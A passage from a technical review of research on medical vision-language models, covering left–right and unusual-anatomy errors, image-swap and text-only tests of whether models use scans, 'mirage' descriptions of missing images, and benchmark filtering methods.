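Memorized anatomy can't fully explain GPT-4o's results either. Scans usually show the patient's right on the left of the image, so a model that relied only on memorized anatomy would score below chance on left–right questions about those slices. GPT-4o and Pixtral scored at chance on them, and above chance only on slices turned so that the patient's right was on the right of the image.

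### Whose left, and which way up

Part of the problem may be that "right" is ambiguous. To a radiologist, "to the right of the stomach" usually means towards the patient's right. A model that used the word this way, despite the prompt directing it to the image, would lose marks in MIRP.

*Medical Image Spatial Grounding with Semantic Sampling* (Yu, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) presents MIS-Ground, a test with 33,864 questions about knee MRI and torso CT scans. The test varies the wording, the direction of the slices and the orientation of the images. Some questions use anatomical terms, such as "superior" (towards the head), and others use everyday ones, such as "above". Some images appear as they would on a radiologist's screen, and others appear in the order in which the file stores the voxels, which can rotate or mirror the picture.

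The detailed results are for Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the models with downloadable weights, using an improved way of choosing words described below. In the standard view, the model scored 69.4 per cent with anatomical terms and 57.8 per cent with everyday ones. In storage order, where the picture conflicts with the usual view, its score with anatomical terms fell to 50.2 per cent, while its score with everyday terms stayed about the same, at 59.9 per cent.

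The model answered 74.0 per cent of the questions about anatomical relations correctly with the image and still answered 69.3 per cent correctly without it. With everyday terms, the text-only score was 40.4 per cent. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and earlier reports of random guessing to the careful design of MIS-Ground, but the text-only scores suggest that much of the model's success comes from anatomical knowledge.

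The third dimension added little difficulty. The model identified the slice direction 77.6 per cent of the time. It scored 68.0 per cent on relations between structures in different slices, compared with 71.7 per cent on relations within a slice.

Points, boxes and coloured masks on the structures had mixed effects:

- In the standard view, each of them added only 2 to 3 points to a score of 57.6 per cent.
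- In storage order with everyday terms, they added up to 8 points to a score of 45.1.
- In storage order with anatomical terms, points cost the model 13 points and boxes cost it 9, from a starting score of 75.3.

Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to a conflict between the markers and the model's learned expectations. That would fit Wolf and colleagues' finding that markers help most when the question contains no anatomy that the model could answer about from memory. However, the starting score of 75.3 per cent is hard to reconcile with the overall 50.2 per cent for the same orientation and wording, so these losses need confirmation.

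The improved way of choosing words, semantic sampling, adds to each candidate token's probability the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, weighted by how similar they are. A language model normally favours the token with the highest probability at each step. Suppose it gives "inferior" a probability of 0.35, "superior" 0.30 and "upper" 0.20. It would then favour "inferior", although "superior" and "upper", which both mean "towards the head", have a higher combined probability. If "upper" has a similarity weight of 0.8 to "superior", semantic sampling raises the total for "superior" to 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.46, and "superior" is chosen. The calculation needs no extra run of the model, so it adds almost no computation.

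Yu and colleagues report that this improved Qwen3-VL-32B by 13.06 per cent, to an accuracy of 66.5 per cent. They don't make clear whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the old score, so the model started at about 53 or about 59 per cent. Either way, a fair number of its errors came from the choice of words. The method has a clear weakness with opposites such as "left" and "right". They appear in similar sentences, so models often represent them similarly, and the method could count the probability of one towards the other. The team also left out replies without an answer in the required format, which may favour models that often break the format.

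### Boxes on the wrong side

Models also make left–right errors when predicting boxes. In the SLAKE location test, 56 requests name a side, such as "left kidney". Chen and colleagues counted a side-swap whenever the centres of the predicted and true boxes were in opposite halves of the image.

| Model | Side-swaps out of 56 | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 75 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 41 | 73 |
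| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 32 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

A model that couldn't see the kidneys would confuse left and right about half the time, giving about 28 swaps. GPT-5.1 made 42, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. It probably followed a consistent but mistaken rule, such as putting the patient's left on the left of the image. That mistake should be easier to fix than poor vision.

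Chen and colleagues decline to call side-swaps a general weakness of VLMs, and the table supports them. GPT-5.1 swapped sides most often and GPT-5.5 least often, though both come from the same company. Researchers who tested only one of them could have concluded that VLMs in general confuse left and right, or that the problem was solved. Newer models are not always better, since Gemini 3 Flash swapped sides far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

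GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't establish that it used the images to find the kidneys. A program that followed the radiologists' convention for displaying slices could choose the correct half without using the image. Testing with flipped copies of the same images would have settled this. Choosing the correct side is also weak evidence of precision, since GPT-5.5 did so while its box scores were low.

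On ordinary photographs, at least, information about left and right does affect the answer. Models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 attach a code to each patch that gives its row and column. One experiment in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reversed these codes along both axes without changing the patches. The main models then gave the same answer to 76 to 82 per cent of left–right questions as they did when the whole photograph was upside down. But some models also favour one side. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71 per cent of the questions, although "left" was correct for only 48 per cent.

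Training and design can reduce left–right errors in medical scans. In *ORGANIC-3D*, Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested encoders that score how well a sentence matches a three-dimensional CT scan but don't write text. Each encoder had to choose between a correct sentence about a finding and the same sentence with the side swapped. On chest scans, no public encoder got more than 66 per cent right, and several were close to 50. COLIPRI was among the best at detecting diseases but chose the correct side 51 per cent of the time.

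Liu and colleagues' own encoder reached 77 per cent on chest scans and 64 per cent on abdominal ones. Most of the gain on chest scans came from its design. COLIPRI still scored about 53 per cent after further training on the same public data. Giving each organ group its own tokens, with the left and right lungs separate, raised the score to 69 per cent, and matching each sentence only to the tokens of the relevant organ raised it to 75. The last 2 points came with further training methods, including mirrored scans with swapped sentences.

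### Six fingers, one kidney

Flipped slices are artificial, but some patients do have unusual anatomy. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matches 100 images of such patients with 100 images of typical anatomy. Its benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, covers seven kinds of image, including CT, X-ray, ultrasound and photographs. The 34 questions are deliberately simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The right answer for an unusual image always differs from the answer for most people.

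The 25 models averaged 71 per cent on typical images and 28 per cent on unusual ones. Mayer and colleagues also measured the bias rate, the share of unusual images for which a model gave the answer for typical anatomy. Three medical students answered the same questions.

| Model | Typical anatomy (%) | Unusual anatomy (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |
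| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 78.0 | 25.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9 | 25.0 | 71.0 |

A program that ignored the image and always gave the textbook answer would score close to 100 per cent on typical images and zero on unusual ones, or about 50 per cent overall. The average model also scored about 50 per cent overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical images but had one of the lower scores on unusual images, so a test with only typical patients would have ranked it first.

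In a horseshoe kidney, the two kidneys are fused at their lower ends. The models reported two kidneys 96 per cent of the time when shown images of fused kidneys, and five fingers 74 per cent of the time when shown hands with extra fingers. GPT-5 got every image wrong for 16 of the 34 questions about unusual anatomy.

Mayer and colleagues tried several ways to improve accuracy on unusual images. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model, accuracy rose from 71 to 78 per cent on typical images but only from 25.0 to 25.9 per cent on unusual ones. More reasoning changed the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on unusual images by 1 to 4 points, in no consistent direction. Adding a warning to the prompt that the image might show a rare case raised the scores of seven of eight models by 4 to 14 points and lowered the score of the eighth, GLM-4.5V, by 6 points. In one experiment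 the models could also answer "Unsure", but they did so for only 2.5 per cent of the unusual images.

However, the models did worse on typical images when the prompt falsely suggested unusual anatomy. This casts doubt on the benefit of a warning, since a model may follow the hint without examining the image any more closely.

The team also asked two models to draw a box around every kidney, finger or other structure and counted the boxes. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number for 83.7 per cent of the typical images and 9.9 per cent of the unusual ones. Mayer and colleagues think this suggests that the error arises before the model puts its answer into words. But a VLM also outputs boxes as text, so a bias towards two kidneys could affect both kinds of answer.

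The students scored 83 per cent, so most of the images are clear enough to read. But the test is small, with only four images of unusual anatomy that concern the tip of the heart, for example. All the images come from public sources, so some models may have trained on them, which would inflate their scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may not fail in the same way, since side-swaps changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

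Specialist networks have a similar weakness. Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, mirrored 180 abdominal CT scans, ran TotalSegmentator on them, and compared the masks with those for the original scans. The Dice score between the two was nearly zero for the spleen and 0.36 to 0.40 for the liver. In one example, the network labelled part of the liver as spleen and the spleen as liver. CADS, which another group trained on far more scans, failed in the same way and mostly on the same scans.

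The cause is probably that the TotalSegmentator team didn't mirror its training images. Developers often do this to get more variety, but a mirrored left kidney looks like a right kidney, so the team left the step out. As a result, the network never learned what a mirrored body looks like. Labelling kidneys by position is still correct in a mirrored patient, because the kidney on the left of the body is the left kidney by definition. MIRP's answer key should also be unaffected, since Wolf and colleagues segmented ordinary scans and turned the slices afterwards. But TotalSegmentator couldn't supply reliable masks for a test on patients whose organs really are mirrored.

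### Position in whole scans

Another way to make textbook knowledge less useful is to ask about disease. A lung nodule can be in any lobe, so knowing anatomy doesn't help much in finding it. *Lost in Volume* (Monon, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with CT-SpatialVQA, a set of 9,077 questions about 1,601 CT scans. The questions cover left and right, up and down, front and back, central and peripheral, what a finding touches or lies within, and how far it extends. GPT-4o wrote them from the radiologists' reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any that the report didn't support or that weren't about position. People checked 12 per cent of the rest and agreed with 95 per cent of those they checked.

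Eight medical models that accept whole scans averaged 34 per cent, and the best, CT-Chat, reached 43.7 per cent. They were weaker at judging up–down and front–back relations than at judging whether something was central or peripheral. A front–back relation is visible in a single axial slice, so the difficulty isn't only in combining slices.

Monon and colleagues describe many of these scores as below random, but the questions have free-text answers, so it's unclear what random would mean. There is also no text-only control to show how well a model could answer without the scan. Some findings are usually on both sides, for example, and a model could learn such patterns from reports. CT-Chat may have had an advantage here, because its developers trained it on reports from the same collection.

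Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, tried to remove questions that a model can answer without the scan. They gave each multiple-choice question to three language models with access to medical literature but no images, and dropped the question if at least two answered correctly. This filter and a check that the questions made medical sense cut the set from 30,799 to 10,487, and radiologists then reduced it to 8,864. So a program that generates position questions from masks will also produce many that need no image.

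On the remaining questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent, GPT-5.4 got 39.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.1. HealthGPT, a medical model, did best with 62.4. A version of LLaVA-Med had the highest score on questions about direction, 73.8 per cent, although LLaVA-Med did worse than random choice when naming images in MMBU. One possible reason is that patterns remain in the wording, because the filter removed only questions that the three language models used for filtering could answer. The models without three-dimensional input also had the help of three slices through the centre of the target.

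### Does rare anatomy matter in practice?

Mirrored organs occur in about 1 in 10,000 people and a horseshoe kidney in about 1 in 500, so one could object that tests like AdversarialAnatomyBench measure performance on cases hospitals rarely see. If 1 per cent of patients had relevantly unusual anatomy, GPT-5's accuracy on Mayer and colleagues' questions would fall from 79.9 to about 79.5 per cent. Relying on expectations can also be reasonable. If an image is blurred and 499 of 500 people have two separate kidneys, the best answer is that the patient does too.

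This is right about average accuracy, but averages hide the patients for whom the error matters. A hospital that scans 50,000 abdomens a year would see about 100 horseshoe kidneys, and at the error rate Mayer and colleagues found, a model would report two separate kidneys in about 96 of them. A surgeon planning an operation needs to know about this kind of difference.

Unusual anatomy is also more common among people who get scans than the birth figures suggest, because surgeons remove kidneys and parts of the bowel, and tumours push organs out of place. Mayer and colleagues add that many individually rare variants together affect a substantial share of patients, though they don't estimate that share.

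If GPT-4o answers from knowledge of normal anatomy when a slice is flipped, it probably does the same when the slice is the right way round, and its correct answers then depend little on the scan. This matters for lesions, because their positions can't be learned from a textbook.

Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models doing worse on patients with unusual anatomy in real clinical tasks. When they turned some of their questions into treatment decisions, three models did better on the unusual cases. The models' explanations suggest that they simply preferred the more cautious option, which was correct for the unusual patients and wrong for the typical ones.

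## Whether a correct answer shows that the model used the image

Flipping a CT slice is one version of a more general test, in which the tester keeps the question, changes the image and checks whether the answer changes to match. For example, a model might correctly answer yes to "Is a pneumothorax present?" for a patient who has one. If the tester swaps in the X-ray of a patient with healthy lungs, the answer should change to no. If the model still answers yes, it probably didn't use the first X-ray to reach its correct answer.

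Whether a model uses the image, in this sense, depends on what it would have answered if the image had been different. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer with two different images, and averages the difference over many questions. The average is zero only if the answers never depend on the image.

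A correct answer does not show that the model used the image, because the question may reveal the answer. A model can also use the image and still misread it. Attention maps, which show the parts of the image that a model weights most heavily, are better evidence of image use, but the answer might have been the same if those parts had looked different.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

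Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran this kind of test on eight systems with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. The questions are of three kinds:

- 1,400 ask whether a finding is present. For each of 13 findings there are 50 X-rays with it and 50 without, and 100 normal X-rays come with a question about any acute abnormality.
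- 452 ask about a finding that a radiologist has marked with a box, so the answer is always yes.
- 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. In 576 of them the sentence contains a planted error.

Five of the systems are VLMs. Two are language models that receive only the question and serve as controls. The last, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding and receives only the X-ray.

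For each question about a finding, the team ran two swaps. The same-label swap uses another patient's X-ray with the same right answer, and the opposite-label swap uses one with the opposite answer. The team then calculated two rates, using only the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of these answers that stay the same after the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after the opposite-label swap. A system that read every X-ray correctly would score 100 per cent on both.

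The difference between them, the swap specificity premium (SSP), is OFR − (100 − UAR). It subtracts the changes that happen merely because the picture is a different one. Here is how it works for four imaginary models that each answered ten questions correctly at first:

| Model | Answers kept after same-label swap | Answers changed after opposite-label swap | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 10 | 10 | 100 − 0 = 100 |
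| Partial reader | 8 | 5 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Changes two answers after any swap | 8 | 2 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Always answers yes | 10 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third model's answers change with the image, but the changes are unrelated to the finding, so it gets the same score as the model that always answers yes.

Both rates also measure accuracy on the new X-rays, because the model should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. The partial reader was right on 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, an average of 65 per cent. Guessing would average 50 per cent, so an SSP of 30 means modest skill.

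These are the results for the real systems, in per cent:

| System | Input | Accuracy on all questions | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | X-ray only | 72.2 (findings only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | both | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | both | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | both | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | both | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
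| LLaVA-Med-7B | both | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B | question only | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | question only | 40.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small changed its answers about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so its changes didn't follow the finding. The top four systems do use the image, but they kept 40 to 52 per cent of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, which made those answers wrong.

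Image use also varied by finding, which a single verdict on whether a model "uses the image" can hide. The top four models changed 67 to 92 per cent of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of them changed only 2 to 6 per cent of those about atelectasis.

A weakness of the swaps is that the replacement X-ray matches the original only in the answer to the question, so the new patient may also have other diseases, tubes or a different type of X-ray. A system's answers could follow the label because of one of these differences rather than the finding itself. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only replacements taken from the same direction as the original, the SSP of the top four systems was 16 to 34, still above zero. The systems also fell into the same groups on CheXpert, a Stanford collection. These results rule out some alternative explanations, but X-rays edited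 to differ only in the finding would be a cleaner test.

### What a model without the X-ray can score

The text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3 per cent on all the questions, higher than two of the VLMs that received the X-rays, but always answering no would have scored 52.0. This control answered yes to 93 per cent of the questions about findings, which helped it on the 452 questions where the finding is always present. It scored 91.8 per cent on those, higher than any VLM that received the X-rays, but always answering yes would have scored 100.

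Lotfinia and colleagues compared balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions that can't be answered reliably without the X-ray. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and on those whose correct answer is "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50. Gemma scored 63.4 and the text-only control scored 53.0. MedGemma-1.5-4B, which received the X-ray, beat the control by only 4.6 points.

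The team also replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma usually refused, with replies such as "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". When Gemma, Qwen or the smaller MedGemma answered a question about a finding, the answer was always "no", so their accuracy equalled the share of those questions for which "no" was correct. With no image, Gemma refused every question about a finding, while Qwen kept 64.3 per cent of its correct answers.

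Removing the image is a weaker test than swapping it because the drop in accuracy depends on the model's default answer without an image and how often that answer is correct in the test set. For example, two models may interpret X-rays equally well, but if one always refuses to answer without an image, its accuracy falls to zero, while the other's falls only slightly if its default answer is often correct.

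### Covering up the finding

A model's answers could match the label of the whole X-ray even if the model doesn't look at the right place. To test for this, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the marked region in the 452 X-rays that had a box. They counted how many correct answers changed, and compared this with how many changed when they blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere.

Covering the finding changed 33.5 per cent of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8 per cent of Gemma's and 17.5 per cent of Qwen's. Covering a rectangle in a far corner changed 3 to 10 per cent, and covering one at a matching position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest, changed 10 to 15 per cent. The marked region therefore matters more than the others, but most correct answers stayed the same when it was covered.

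Those answers were not necessarily guesses. RAD-DINO had the best SSP but changed only 6.3 per cent of its answers when the finding was covered. Some evidence may lie outside the box, for instance when a disease affects both lungs. The boxes may also be inaccurate. Of the 120 that two radiologists checked, one judged 58 accurate and the other 47. Radiologists also kept most of their correct answers when the region was black. One changed 38.4 per cent of correct answers, and another changed 13.3 per cent.

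Those two radiologists also read a balanced set of 200 X-rays and scored 86.0 and 82.0 per cent, while the systems scored 50.0 to 73.0 per cent. The gap is probably real, but the radiologists had a small advantage because they saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems received them at 224 by 224. On another 80 X-rays, all showing the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8 and 81.3 per cent, while LLaVA-Med scored 100 per cent because it answered yes every time.

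The models' confidence doesn't help identify which answers depend on the marked region. Qwen gave an average probability of 82 per cent to the correct answers that changed when the region was blacked out, and 94 per cent to those that didn't.

The eight systems don't include any GPT, Claude or Gemini model, because the team needed token probabilities for the confidence analysis. The swaps need only the answers, so anyone could run them on those models too.

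### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model may give a detailed explanation of a picture without having looked at it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories that refer to images but come without them. One example is "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide". The paper calls a reply a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing any doubt.

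The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirage replies more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most gave mirage replies 90 to 100 per cent of the time. For the tissue question, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook details. When asked to name a molecule, Gemini 3 Pro invented one with a five-membered ring and worked out its full chemical name in four steps.

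The invented medical findings tend to indicate serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from a missing ECG, skin photograph, brain MRI, chest X-ray or pathology slide, 200 times for each type of image. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. The prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment, which made the mistake more likely, but a failed upload in a hospital system could create the same situation.

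Not every model behaves this way, as Gemma's refusals show. Asadi and colleagues also found that the companies' own chat apps detected the missing image more often than the same models did through the developer interface. The result mainly weakens the case for treating a model's explanation as evidence that it used the image. If a model can describe a kidney slide that isn't there, its fluent description of a real slide doesn't prove that the details came from the image.

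### How much of a benchmark score survives without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models' scores without the images were 70 to 80 per cent of their scores with them, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of that range.

This ratio doesn't account for guessing. The VQA-RAD questions in this test all have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 70 per cent with the images and guessed at random without them would still keep about 71 per cent of its score.

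Better evidence comes from a small language model that can't process images. The team trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading VLM and scored more than 10 per cent higher than the radiologists. The questions must therefore contain strong clues to the answers, perhaps because of how people or programs wrote them.

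Benchmarks differ greatly in how much a correct answer depends on the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from the medical journal NEJM and one from JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with pictures. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on the JAMA ones. A doctor could often make the diagnosis from the description alone too, so answering without the picture isn't always a fault.

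They therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture, such as a bare "What is the diagnosis?". GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the images and 37.7 per cent without them, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o had the lowest score without the images, 3.4 per cent, because it usually refused to answer, which was probably the best behaviour.

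To find out where the extra 18 points came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. As they replaced one, two, three and then all four, GPT-5's score without the images dropped from 37.7 to 33.1, 29.2, 24.3 and 20.0 per cent. So the model had relied on the particular set of options, either because it had seen the published question during training or because one option looked the most typical of the set. With the images, the same replacements raised its score to 90.9 per cent, since unrelated options are easy to rule out from the image.

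MMBU is much harder to guess. D'Cunha and colleagues ran five models with downloadable weights with and without the images, and these are the average F1 scores on the closed questions:

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.405 | 0.211 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.383 | 0.226 |
| OctoMed-7B | 0.361 | 0.161 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.309 | 0.201 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.299 | 0.110 |

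Without images, the models score 0.182 on average, against 0.180 for random choice. MMBU's rules against revealing wording may have helped keep this score low, though D'Cunha and colleagues didn't test that. But three models scored above random choice without the image, so some questions may still contain clues. MedGemma-4B scored well below it, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Every model did better with the images, so they must all have used them to some extent, but this doesn't show whether they looked at the right part.

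### Removing the questions that models can guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method catches too few of them. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image had been removed than when the image was left out without notice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, the guessing prompt gave lower scores in 23 of 30 subjects and higher scores in 5.

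Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had the image, and reasons more cautiously from the text when it is told the image is missing. They did not examine the model's internal workings, so this explanation is a guess. A developer who wants to find guessable questions should leave the image out without telling the model.

Their own filter, B-Clean, does this in three steps:

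1. Each model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
2. The tester deletes every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions, then deletes any other questions that model can answer. Asadi and colleagues skipped this step when they applied the filter to MMMU-Pro and two medical or biological benchmarks. The scores are percentages, given before and after filtering.

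| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions left | Removed (%) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.9 → 39.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

The filter removes many questions that models answered correctly by luck, so this doesn't show that three quarters of the questions can be answered without the image. The two biomedical benchmarks have five options per question. If three models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the questions. The filter would therefore delete almost half of a benchmark even if the text gave no clue to the answers.

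The models may have learned something from the microscope images even though their MicroVQA scores are close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The filter keeps only questions on which every model's text-based answer was wrong. A model that still relies on the text will do worse than chance on these questions, which can cancel out what it gains from the image. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

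### Two kinds of mirage

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suspect that two processes lead to mirage answers. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model works out the answer from the wording alone. In the second, the spurious image, the model builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from it.

They looked for signs of this inside two models with downloadable weights, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model answered questions with and without the image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, the team labelled the reply with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer when it wasn't given the image, they labelled the reply with the image as not mirage-like. They also reworded each question four times to get pairs of replies about the same image that had different labels. Then they trained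 probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's internal numbers.

On the pairs, the basic probe was right 57 to 75 per cent of the time when it read the model's main internal signal, and it did best on VQA-RAD. A classifier that saw only the text of the replies did worse, so the probe was detecting more than wording. When given the question text instead of a bare "What is the answer?", Ovis was less confident of the correct answer on VQA-RAD but about three times as confident on MMMU-Pro. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that mirages on VQA-RAD are mostly spurious images, and that the other benchmarks produce a mixture.

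The evidence for two separate processes is thin. When Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes only on the questions that seem to need an image, the probes didn't get better at separating the two labels, though they should have if mixing the two kinds had been the problem. They call the division a hypothesis, not a causal finding. The division would matter if it were real, because cleaning up the wording of benchmarks would reduce only the first kind.

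Their labels also depend on the assumption, common in this work, that a model isn't using the image it is given if it gives the same answer without it.

### Why a guessable question proves little about the model

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it is there. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, kept 64.3 per cent of its correct answers about chest X-rays without the image, but its SSP of 22.7 shows that its answers depend on the X-ray when it has one.

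The B-Clean results support the same point. The model had answered every remaining question wrongly without the image. If it had ignored the images, it would have given the same wrong answers again, apart from random variation between runs. Instead, GPT-5.1 got 67.1 per cent of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions and 41.1 per cent of the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions right.

Gu and colleagues interpret one of their results too pessimistically. For 40 NEJM questions, they replaced the picture with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, which they take as a sign of brittle links between pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the picture would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. GPT-5 chose the answer that matched the new picture about half the time, far more than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Gu and colleagues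 acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder.

The text-only guesser reached the top rank on ReXVQA without any X-rays, which shows a problem with ReXVQA but not how GPT or Gemini models treat an X-ray. Marcus goes further than this evidence in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, taking the rank as proof that "something is deeply wrong". Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images".

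Questions that can be guessed without the image can also do harm in training. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model can ignore the image and still come close to the best possible training score if the image adds little information about the answer beyond what the question provides. For example, if the wording alone makes "no" the right answer 90 per cent of the time, a model that ignores the image and gives "no" a probability of 90 per cent has an average penalty of 0.47 bits per question, while a model that reads the image perfectly has none. If the wording makes "no" right 99 per cent of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.08 bits. Training on such questions therefore rewards a model very little for learning to read the scan.

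Training data also rarely contain blank or mismatched images, so models are seldom trained to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models, some of them several times, on questions paired with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and an unrelated one. The target answer for the last three pointed out the problem. The share of mirage answers to such images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's scan.

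This training also led the models to refuse some valid images. Across four training runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point, the share of valid images it wrongly declined ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent. A model can learn to decline a blank image without learning to read a real one correctly, so a model trained this way would still need a test like the X-ray swaps.

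## Whether locating a structure and answering about it go together

The X-ray swaps test whether an answer depends on the image at all. Researchers who train models to draw boxes often make a more specific assumption, that a model answers a question about an organ by finding the organ and then examining it. To answer "Is the left kidney enlarged?", the model would have to find the kidney, see it in enough detail and judge its size. If it looked at the spleen instead, it could be right only by luck.

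If a model's answers about a structure depend on locating it, wrong answers should come with attention in the wrong place, and showing the model the right place should correct many of them. Training a model to locate organs should also improve its answers, and models that locate structures well should answer well.

### Where models look when they answer

A model can fail on "What diseases are included in the picture?" because it doesn't know what the disease looks like, or because it knows but looks in the wrong place. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VGMED, a dataset for studying where models look separately from what they know about medicine. It has 13,962 medical images, each with a bounding box, from more than 40 segmentation datasets, and about 28,000 questions written by GPT-4 and reviewed by doctors. Each question is about a specific organ or lesion,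 or a visible property such as its size or shape, so the model needs less medical knowledge to know what to look for. The separation is incomplete because a model asked about the pancreas still has to know what a pancreas looks like.

The team used the attention maps of eight medical models instead of asking the models for boxes. Their main measure, the attention ratio, divides the attention inside the true box by what the box would get if attention were spread evenly. A box that covers 5 per cent of the image and gets 10 per cent of the attention has a ratio of 2. Two further measures compare the whole attention map with the box, and their scores get worse if the attention is concentrated in one corner of the box.

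All eight models did worse on the medical images than on everyday photographs with questions made in the same way. Box size is unlikely to explain the gap, because small boxes raise the highest possible attention ratio but tend to worsen the other two measures, and the models did worse on all three with medical images. LLaVA-1.5, a general model, also did badly on the medical images, while the medical models coped with photographs, so the difficulty seems to come from the kind of image and not from one family of models.

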